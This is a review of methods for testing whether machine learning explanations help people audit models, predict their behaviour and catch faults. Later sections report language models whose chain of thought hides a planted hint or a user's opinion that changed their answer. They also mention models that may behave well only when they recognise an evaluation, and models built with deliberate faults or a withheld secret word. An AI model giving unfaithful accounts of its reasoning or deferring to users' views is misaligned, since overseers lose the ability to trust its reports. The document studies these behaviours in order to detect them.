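# Evaluating whether explanations of machine learning models support auditing and transfer

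## What explanations are expected to provide beyond accuracy

A machine learning model is a program whose internal numbers a training algorithm has adjusted to make its outputs fit many examples. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input with the output the developers want, such as a patient's records with "died" or "survived", a loan application with "repaid" or "defaulted", or a photograph with "dog" or "flute". Developers keep some examples out of training, and the model's test accuracy is the share of these it gets right. An explanation is any output meant to show why the model behaves as it does, such as a heat map over an image or a sentence in plain language.

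In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) took the demand for explanations as a sign that test accuracy doesn't capture everything people want from a model. Computing accuracy requires only predictions and correct answers, so people who have that figure and still want an explanation must care about something it doesn't measure. Some of these concerns are hard to express as a formula. For example, a hiring algorithm should choose productive people, but it should also be ethical and legal. Other concerns involve conditions that the test data do not contain.

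Lipton found five objectives in the literature. People want to *trust* a model. A police department may believe a model's crime forecasts and still doubt that the model accounts for racial bias in its training data. They want clues about *causality*, as when a regression linking smoking with lung cancer suggests a hypothesis that scientists can test. They want *transferability*, meaning that the model keeps working when conditions change. Credit scores are a problem case, because applicants can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending. *Informativeness* means getting more from the model than its answer. A diagnostic model, for example, could show the doctor similar past cases. Finally, people want *fair and ethical decisions*, such as some assurance that a model predicting who will reoffend does not discriminate by race. This concern is also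 part of the European debate over a "right to explanation".

### The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

For transferability Lipton's main example was a medical one, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe in detail. In the mid-1990s researchers on a large multi-institution project trained models to predict the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones as outpatients, which is cheaper and also safer for them. Neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple numerical units, came out as the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up one weighted term per feature. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above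 a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is coin-flipping.)

The team was also training a rule learner, which was less accurate but readable. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) recounts that it produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but when the researchers showed them the rule, the doctors said it was probably a true pattern. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and come in early. Hospitals then admit them at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients.

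So the rule was right about the records. It was right about the held-out records too, because those patients had gone through the same habits of care, and a model that rated asthmatics as low risk scored better for it. The trouble starts when a hospital uses the prediction to decide who gets the care. The data allow a model to estimate

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual intensive treatment}),$$

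whereas triage depends on

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home}).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthmatics die under intensive treatment, 11% of other patients die, and 25% of asthmatics would die if sent home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthmatics will pass every test on the old records, but if a hospital sends asthmatics home because their predicted risk is low, 25% of them will die. More data of the same kind would not reveal this danger. Caruana made this point in an interview with Sean Sylvia (2024), *Opening the "Black Box"*, using the example of a hospital that gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition. The hospital's records contain no evidence of what happens to such patients without aspirin.

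The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients because they worried about patterns they had not spotted. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. They had inferred that the networks shared this problem because the rule learner had it, without finding it in the networks themselves. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same mistake about asthma, but as a single weight that they could change by hand. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a newer type of readable model. It showed the asthma effect again, along with two suspicious effects that the original study had missed. Chronic lung disease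 and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk.

The explanation that treatment lowered asthma patients' risk is the doctors' best guess, and Lipton added "presumably" to it in the revised version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Caruana points out that an insurer, who needs to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get, should want asthma to count as low risk. To recognize the rule as a problem for the hospital, somebody had to read it, know how the hospital planned to use the predictions, and know enough medicine to see the conflict.

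### Why trust alone is a poor target

Informativeness, transferability and ethical auditing can be tested because each implies a task that a person should do better with the explanation than without it. A user might predict the model's next output or make a better decision, a developer might catch a pattern that will fail at another hospital, and an auditor might discover that a lender's model relies on race. An experimenter can give the explanation to some people, withhold it from others and measure the difference in performance, called the uplift. Causality is harder to test this way because the explanation supplies only a hypothesis, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and testing it requires studying smoking and cancer rather than the model.

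Trust is easy to measure by asking people how much they trust a model, but Lipton distinguishes three meanings of the word. If trust means confidence that the model performs well, a good accuracy figure already provides it. If it means feeling at ease with the model, it may increase without anything having improved. If it means confidence that the model will serve the real goals in the real setting, it is sensible to want, but transferability and ethics already cover it.

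Explanations can also increase trust when they shouldn't. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton criticized the common claim that doctors will reject any model whose decisions can't be explained. He argued that winning doctors' acceptance gives researchers no clear problem to solve, and that few researchers had asked what doctors wanted to know. A developer who needs only acceptance can get it with a plausible story. Lipton compared this to college admissions, where officials attribute decisions to virtues such as "leadership" that often disguise racial or gender discrimination. In the pneumonia project, by contrast, the readable rule was valuable because it made people trust the models less.

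### Transparent models and post hoc explanations

The model that Caruana and colleagues used in 2015 is transparent, meaning that people can see how it works by reading the model itself. It has the form

$$\text{log-odds of death} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where each $x_j$ is a feature such as age or temperature, each $f_j$ is a curve that anyone can plot, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of features. A patient's score is the sum of the values read off these graphs. To remove the asthma effect, an expert sets one graph to zero. A post hoc explanation, by contrast, comes from a separate method applied to a model already trained, and it may leave the mechanism in the dark. Lipton put the contrast as two questions: how does the model work, and what else can it tell me?

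Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that where lives and liberty are at stake, developers should build transparent models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary, so an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know when. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs can misdescribe how the model produces them. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin worked with, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, which the first model never uses. Rudin believes that journalists at ProPublica made roughly this error about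 COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions.

She also calls it a myth that transparency must reduce accuracy. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no rearrest for everyone else.

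Lipton had raised a problem with this position two years earlier. A model is transparent in the strict sense only if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time. A compact neural network might meet that standard when a linear model with thousands of weights or a very deep decision tree does not. Individual weights can also mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

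The second study in the paper by Caruana and colleagues supports both Rudin's point about faithfulness and Lipton's about how much a person can take in. The task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, from 3,956 features. The additive model nearly matched the best black-box method, with an AUC of 0.7833 against 0.7835, as Rudin would expect. But it had 4,456 terms, and the researchers showed only the top six for each of three patients, acknowledging that six terms do not fully explain a prediction. Those terms are still part of the model's actual calculation, which is not guaranteed with post hoc methods. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful features. Nobody has a three-rule substitute for a large language model, so anyone auditing one has to rely on post hoc methods.

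### Kinds of explanation

*Feature attribution* scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For images, the result is often a saliency map, which marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. Lipton warns that such a map holds only for that exact input. Rudin shows one image whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same.

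*Concept scores* explain a model's output using concepts that people can name instead of pixels. The user collects examples of a concept, such as stripes, and the method measures how much the model's output for "zebra" changes when its internal state moves in the direction that corresponds to stripes.

*Ranking of training examples* orders the training data by influence on a given prediction, typically by estimating how the prediction would change if one example had been left out of training. This differs from showing the cases the model represents as most similar, since a similar case may not have influenced the prediction.

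A language model can produce a *self-explanation* when a user asks for the reasons behind its answer. It can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a *chain of thought*. In both cases, the answer may not have depended on the reasons the model wrote. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers cut the chain of thought short or put errors into it and often got the same answer.

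Other methods start from activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes between input and output. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A person or another model then labels each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, so a plausible label may describe only something correlated with what the feature does.

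An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) used one to extract a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that oracles are difficult to evaluate because they may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text.

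A *natural-language autoencoder* describes a model's activations without needing a question about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation $h$ in words and another to rebuild it from those words alone. Training minimized the squared distance $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ between the activation and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The reconstructions capture 60 to 80% of the variance in the original activations. The descriptions are fluent, but some contain false claims about the text that produced the activation.

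### Faithful, convincing and useful

All of these outputs can look good, which is one reason people confuse three different properties. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two of them. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible, or convincing, if people find it persuasive. Lipton describes a system whose explanations were plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. One model chose actions, and a second model, trained on what human players had said about their own play, described the strategy in words. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences.

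Faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody can observe a model's reasons directly. Researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their results can vary with the task and the model. Šekrst and Geld object that one proxy, reconstruction, rewards a description for picking out the right activation, regardless of what it claims the activation does. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second with a false account of the state's purpose would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

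Changing the activation and observing the output is a better check. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an intermediate "Texas" feature active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with "California", the model answered "Sacramento". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their own method this way. They edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and converted the edit into a change in the activation, which altered the rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the activation to the output, but think it doesn't establish whether the description is right about the activation's role.

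Usefulness depends on what somebody can do with the explanation, and it can vary separately from the other two properties. A printout of every weight in a network is perfectly faithful, but almost nobody could use it. Similar past cases may help a doctor even if they reveal nothing about how the model works. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that the descriptions improved on every measured task over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at revealing how the model had solved a math problem or in which period an author had written a passage.

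Explanations still need to be faithful to the model. Rudin imagines a rule that explains a rearrest model's predictions by race when the model actually uses age and criminal record. The rule could help a user guess most of the model's outputs, but it would fail on a sixty-year-old Black defendant with no criminal record, and a test made up of typical defendants might not include anyone like him.

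## How to turn an expectation into a test

To measure an explanation's uplift, an experimenter has to choose the task, who does it, and what the group without the explanation sees instead. A poor choice of any of these can make a worthless explanation appear to help, or hide the benefit of a good one.

### Name the decision

The claim that an explanation "helps users understand the model" is hard to test because no result would clearly contradict it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that claims about a model's inner workings should be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would prove them wrong. Claims about usefulness should be falsifiable too. For example, the claim "With these heat maps, radiologists will reject more of the model's wrong diagnoses" would be proved wrong if radiologists rejected no more of them than before.

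The decision has to be specific because an explanation that helps with one task can be useless for another. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tested two kinds of feature attribution on online workers. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behavior around one input, and SHAP divides the output among the features using a formula from game theory. Some workers were asked whether the output would rise if a given feature rose. They were right 69.4% of the time with LIME, 41.4% with SHAP and 48.6% with no explanation. Others were asked whether the training data contained a fault, which the researchers had introduced by replacing some high earners' ages with the average age. They were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP, 48.0% with LIME and 40.7% with the model's predictions alone. These figures are rough because each group had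 only 20 people, but a developer who had run only the second test would have picked the wrong method for loan applicants who want to know whether a higher income would help.

### Find cases with known answers

If a test involves predicting a model's output, the experimenter can get the right answers by running the model. It is harder to know whether an ordinary model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the model's task. Researchers therefore plant shortcuts themselves so that they know the right answer. For the same reason, they test audits on model organisms, which are models built with a deliberate fault.

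In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers labeled reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in the positive ones and to "a" in the negative ones, so that only the articles predicted the label. A model trained on these reviews reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. People often read a model's attention weights as a measure of each word's importance. If that reading were right, the articles should have received almost all the weight. They received 8.6%, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

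In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) advise experimenters who plant a shortcut to confirm that the model has learned it by checking that accuracy drops on the original data. The shortcut should also look natural. An earlier team had inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones, which produced ungrammatical sentences that a reader could notice without the help of an explanation. Idahl and colleagues instead removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from the data. On test sentences with that word, the resulting model did no better than chance (47.5%).

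Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences were affected, so a user who read 20 random sentences would have at best an even chance of seeing "movie" at least once. Many experiments make explanations look more useful than they are by showing users only cases in which the fault appears. In practice, nobody could pick those cases without already knowing about the fault.

The test cases must also distinguish the explanation's claim from competing explanations. In a hypothetical example from Lee and colleagues, a neuron leads a translation model to choose masculine Spanish words. In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron may respond to the profession, which would suggest bias, or to a gender stated in the sentence, which would not. To tell which, the test must include a man who isn't a doctor or a doctor who isn't a man.

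An easier way to get "right answers" is to ask people which words or pixels they would have highlighted. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) lists this as a trap. A model may have used something no person would, and then a faithful explanation scores lower than an unfaithful one that matches what people highlighted.

### Choose the user

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

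- *Application-grounded* evaluation uses domain experts on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. It tests directly what the developer wants to know, but experts are expensive and scarce.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses a simplified task that lay people can do, such as predicting the model's output. It is cheaper and allows larger samples, and it suits general questions, such as which explanations people can follow under time pressure.
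- *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no people, only a formula that scores the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly for measures that earlier human experiments have validated, and also for immature methods or where human experiments would be unethical.

Lay people can stand in for experts only if the task does not depend on expert knowledge. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports a study in which 320 lay users judged whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. All of them saw the classifier's label and confidence, and some also saw the three most similar training photographs with that label. The similar photographs raised accuracy from 72.44% to 76.08% on ImageNet, a standard collection that includes many everyday objects, but lowered it from 61.71% to 57.20% on dog breeds, which most people know less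 well. Eleven machine learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. Those shown similar photographs scored 76.67% and those shown heat maps scored 68.00%, the same order as among lay users, although the groups had only six and five members.

Testing with a simulated user is even cheaper. Chen and colleagues trained a model, or "agent", on the information a participant would see, paired with the correct answers, and then measured its accuracy on new cases. When the task was to predict whether the output would rise, the agent was 92.9% accurate with LIME after four examples. With SHAP it was only 64.9% accurate after 1,000 examples, close to its 60.3% with no explanation. People also did best with LIME, but they were only 69.4% accurate. The agent's accuracy shows whether the explanation contains the answer, which people may still fail to find. Chen and colleagues therefore use agents to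 choose which explanations to test in a human study, and warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people. An agent can also miss things a person would recognize, such as the doctors' likely explanation of the asthma rule, unless its training examples convey how hospitals treat such patients.

Language models can take the place of human participants without special training. *ConSim* (2025) uses them to compare explanations on a scale too large for human studies. It cites evidence that their results tend to correlate with those of people, but still treats them as an approximation. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from simulating them accurately. The task did not involve explanations, so the result is a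 reason for caution more than direct evidence. If a developer plans to have AI agents carry out the audits, the agents are the real users, and a test on people would be the approximation.

### Choose the comparison

The choice of baseline can double an apparent benefit. Using unaltered ImageNet photographs, Nguyen and colleagues compared people with an automatic rule that accepted every label above a confidence threshold. People with heat maps beat the rule by about 6 to 8 percentage points, but people who saw only the label and the confidence score beat it by 4 points. About half of the gain came from adding a person, and without the second group, all of it would have been attributed to the heat maps.

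Even a comparison with no explanation can be too weak a test. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations increase user satisfaction regardless of their quality, so higher satisfaction than with no explanation is little evidence that an explanation is good. A stronger test compares the explanation with a placebo. Nguyen and colleagues gave one group heat maps from a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a picture and never consults the classifier. Over all the ImageNet images in the study, users with this placebo scored 72.06%, users with no heat map scored 72.44%, and users of GradCAM, which computes a heat map from the classifier's last convolutional layer, scored 72.58%. Anything GradCAM revealed about the classifier did not measurably help users with this decision.

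The comparison should also include the easiest alternative to using the explanation. An auditor who suspects a loan model of using race can change the race in an application and run the model again, and an auditor of a chatbot can ask it questions. If both groups have the same amount of time and the group without explanations can query the model freely, the uplift shows what the explanation adds to ordinary testing. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing with explanations written by people, which indicates how much the explanation could still improve.

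### Keep the user blind

Users who know where the faults are will find them whatever explanation they are given, and users who know only how many there are can adjust their answers to match that number. Nguyen and colleagues included adversarial images, which are photographs altered slightly to make the classifier err. They mixed these at random with ordinary photographs without telling users which were which. They also gave each user only one kind of explanation, because switching between kinds makes the task harder.

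Users can see whether there is a heat map on the screen. A placebo helps here as well, because both groups then see a heat map and neither needs to know which kind it has. If users answer in their own words, the person who scores the answers shouldn't know which group wrote them.

### Count misses and false alarms

Suppose 10 of 100 models rely on a shortcut, and reviewers with explanations flag 8 of these 10 and also 45 of the 90 sound models.

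| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on a shortcut | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

The reviewers caught 80% of the faulty models, but that figure is misleading on its own because only 8 of their 53 flags (15%) were right. A developer who follows up every flag will investigate 45 sound models. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the reviewers judged 53 of the 100 models correctly, while passing every model without looking would have been correct for 90 and caught no faults.

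The share of correct flags depends on how common the fault is. If $h$ is the share of faulty models that the reviewers flag, $f$ the share of sound models that they flag, and $\pi$ the share of all models that are faulty, then

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)} .$$

With $h = 0.8$, $f = 0.5$ and $\pi = 0.1$, this gives 15%. If a researcher plants shortcuts in half of the test models, $\pi$ becomes 0.5 and the same reviewers would be right in 62% of their flags. Reports should therefore give $h$ and $f$ separately, for both groups, so that readers can use the $\pi$ they expect in their own setting. A rate of 15% may be good enough if checking a flag takes an hour and a missed fault could kill patients.

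### Report the uplift with its uncertainty

Suppose an auditor with an explanation succeeds in 8 of 16 independent runs. The standard error of a success rate $p$ over $n$ runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{16}} = 0.125,$$

or 12.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The uplift is less certain still, because the group without the explanation has an error of its own. If it also has 16 runs and a rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 18 points, and an uplift below roughly 35 points is hard to distinguish from luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, an experimenter would need nearly 400 runs per group. The runs must also be independent. Sixteen attempts by one auditor on one model say little about other auditors or other models.

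Experiments with people can use fewer participants if each answers many questions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people use heat maps of four levels of correctness to predict how a simulated AI would classify a curve. Each person made 20 scored predictions. The researchers assumed that individual accuracies would have a standard deviation of 17.3 points, and calculated that 50 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point difference. They registered this plan before collecting data.

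They also decided in advance that the smallest loss they needed to rule out was 10 points, or two more errors in 20 predictions. This let them distinguish "no meaningful difference" from "too little data to tell", which a single significance test does not do. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points between the two least correct kinds of heat map, and the data ruled out a loss as large as 10. The comparison between the two most correct kinds was inconclusive, because accuracy fell by 6.6 points with a 95% interval running from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. Individual accuracies in the most correct group had varied more than planned, with a standard deviation of 23.7 points.

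### Can an automatic score replace people?

Most researchers skip these steps and compute a score. The most useful automatic checks are those that an explanation can fail outright. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two. In one, the experimenter replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checks whether the heat map changes. In the other, the experimenter trains a second model on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorize the labels, and compares its heat maps with the original model's. A heat map that stays the same in either test cannot help anyone debug the model.

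Plain gradient maps and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while tracing the output back to the pixels, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. Some other methods, such as Integrated Gradients, were harder to judge. After the researchers randomized many layers, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of its scores no longer matched those in the original map. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures similar to some of the heat maps, so a map that outlines the right object may contain no information about the model. Passing also doesn't show that a method helps users. GradCAM passed, but it gave Nguyen and colleagues' users no measurable advantage over the placebo.

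Researchers have since run similar checks on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A common score measures how well a language model can use a feature's label to recognize text that activates the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and often got scores close to those for trained models. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens (words or pieces of words), which may make them easy to label. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but fixed parts of the SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on labels and 0.73 on edits to the model's behavior, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

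*SAEBench* (2025) is more favorable to SAEs. SAEs from a trained language model clearly beat those from a random one on most measures that test for known concepts, and slightly beat them on labels. But *SAEBench* randomized the language model, while Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE, so it doesn't answer their objection. It also cautions that random language models start from a lower baseline on concept tests, which could make such comparisons misleading.

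An explanation that passes a check does not necessarily help its users. Nguyen and colleagues compared three common scores with their users' accuracy on each image. All three scores measure how well a heat map matches a box that a person has drawn around the object, rather than how faithful the map is to the classifier. The highest correlation was 0.22, and for most combinations of method and dataset the correlations lay between −0.12 and 0.07. The comparison covered only images that the classifier had labeled correctly, so it could not show whether the scores predict users' success in catching errors.

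*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found a similarly weak link between metrics and people's ratings of quality for explanations that show what change to the input would change the output. Combining several metrics did not reliably strengthen the link. However, people can rate an explanation highly even if it doesn't help them do anything better.

Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by controlling faithfulness directly and measuring how well people performed. They generated random curves, each with a peak or valley that determined its class, and heat maps that covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that peak or valley. Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more. Their average accuracy was 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% respectively, where guessing gives 50%. So faithfulness mattered, but improving a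 method from 55% to 70% would not have measurably helped users. Even with perfect heat maps, many participants stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 in that group could name the pattern that determined the class.

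## Testing whether explanations help predict a model's behavior

Someone who understands why a loan model rejected an applicant should be able to say what it would do if the applicant earned more. A model is simulatable if people can predict its outputs on new inputs, and an explanation passes a simulatability test if people predict better with it than without it. The test checks explanation methods that people also want to use on questions they can't settle by running the model, such as whether it behaved well only because it recognized that it was being evaluated. The predictions themselves are rarely useful, since anyone with access to the model can run it instead.

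### Tests with people and with student models

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran two kinds of simulation test with 32 undergraduates. In the forward test, participants predicted the model's output on new inputs. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an explanation of it, and then predicted the output for an edited version of that input. One model predicted whether film reviews were positive, and another used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

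Earlier forward tests had suffered from leakage, meaning that the explanation gives away the answer. LIME, for example, displays the probability that the model assigned to its output, so a participant who sees a LIME explanation of a test input can read off the prediction. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) describe an extreme case where a method highlights the first word of a text for one output and the second word for the other. Anyone who noticed this pattern would score 100% without learning anything about how the model works. Explanations that don't use such a code leak too, since a sentence like "the reviewer praises the acting" makes a positive prediction easy to guess.

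*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring how well an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output while controlling for how much the explanation gives that output away. Hase and Bansal instead explained one set of examples and tested people on another. In their forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions. The researchers balanced the test inputs between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that nobody could do well by giving the true answer instead of the model's. They also required participants to answer every item, because otherwise a method that explains only a few cases would look better than it is.

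Only two of the five methods produced a statistically significant gain. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data, from an average of 71%, but by only 1 point on film reviews. A method that shows the most similar typical example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 10 points, from 63%. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, one of the two significant gains could easily be luck. Participants gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of four methods, but it had no clear effect on accuracy for either kind of data.

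People can study only a few dozen examples in a session, so Pruthi and colleagues replaced them with student models that learn from hundreds or thousands. They compare the student to an applicant trying to work out how an admissions committee decides. The applicant can study past applications and outcomes, and if the committee also gave useful reasons, the applicant would get better at predicting its next decisions. In the experiment, a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts the teacher's outputs on new inputs without seeing any explanations. The explanations are worth

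$$A(f_{S,\hat{E}}, f_T) - A(f_{S,\hat{D}}, f_T),$$

where $A$ is the share of new inputs on which the student $f_S$ agrees with the teacher $f_T$, $\hat{E}$ is the training data with explanations and $\hat{D}$ is the same data without them. Because the student has no explanation at test time, nothing can leak. An explanation could still cheat by listing all the teacher's weights, so the researchers allowed only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words.

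They first tried this with passages that people had highlighted in film reviews to justify their own verdicts. With 600 reviews, the highlights raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, about what it reached with 1,200 reviews and no highlights (81.1%). The gain appeared when training pushed the student's attention toward the highlighted words, but not when the student was trained to reproduce the highlights as a second task (75.2%).

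Among automatic methods, attention weights and Integrated Gradients helped students most, while plain gradient maps and LIME helped least. The good result for attention is surprising because in the planted-article experiment, the only informative words received barely more than their share of attention. A method may help a student imitate a model on ordinary texts and still miss the one feature an auditor needs to find.

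*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) adapted the counterfactual test to language models that explain their answers in words. These explanations often have no bearing on a given edit, so the observer may answer that they can't tell. The paper scores explanations on two properties. An explanation is general if it lets the observer predict the model's output on many other inputs, and precise if those predictions are right. Suppose a model rates a patient as high risk and explains that the patient is over 60. This explanation is general because it applies to many patients, but it is imprecise if the model rates most other people over 60 as low risk. An explanation that listed all of the patient's readings might be perfectly precise but not general, because it might apply to no other patient.

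### Hints planted in the prompt

Developers often read a model's chain of thought to find out why it gave an answer. Most tests of whether they should trust the chain of thought add a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", to a multiple-choice question. If the model answers A without the hint and B with it, the hint changed the answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

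Turpin and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2023 by showing that models used the evidence in a prompt selectively to reach an answer that seemed settled in advance. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic, reported hint tests on models trained to reason at length before answering.

Hase and Potts (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Their main set of cues changed the model's answers on 35% of questions from MMLU, a standard exam covering many subjects. They then had a second model read the chain of thought and predict what gpt-oss-120b would have answered without the cue. On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model caught only 12% of the answers that a cue had changed.

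In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and added that they thought the answer was no. In its reasoning, the model treated the offense as minor and concluded "no". Without the user's remark, the model answered "yes". Someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the user's opinion influenced the answer.

In hint tests, the experimenter knows the cause, but the tests cover only that one cause. They become less informative as models improve, because if a model ignores the hint, there is no effect to measure. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also objects that a language model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same prompt. A changed answer may therefore be due to chance rather than the hint, so experimenters need repeated runs.

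### Do language models know what would change their answers?

A clinician might ask a model what would have to be different for it to rate a patient as low risk, and the model might answer that a blood pressure of 110 would be enough. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested answers of this kind from seven language models. They used prediction tasks small enough to run each model on every possible input, so they knew exactly where its decision changed. The income task, for example, had 1,920 possible inputs, one for each combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. They called a model's proposed edit to the input valid if it changed the decision in a fresh conversation, and minimal if no smaller edit would have done so.

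When the researchers asked only for an edit that would change the decision, the edits were usually valid but far too large. OpenAI's o3 gave valid edits every time, but on house prices it overshot by 42% of the data's range. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. A seller would learn almost nothing from this valid edit about what affects the model's decision.

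When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient edit, the models often made edits that were too small instead. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 15% of the answers were exactly right.

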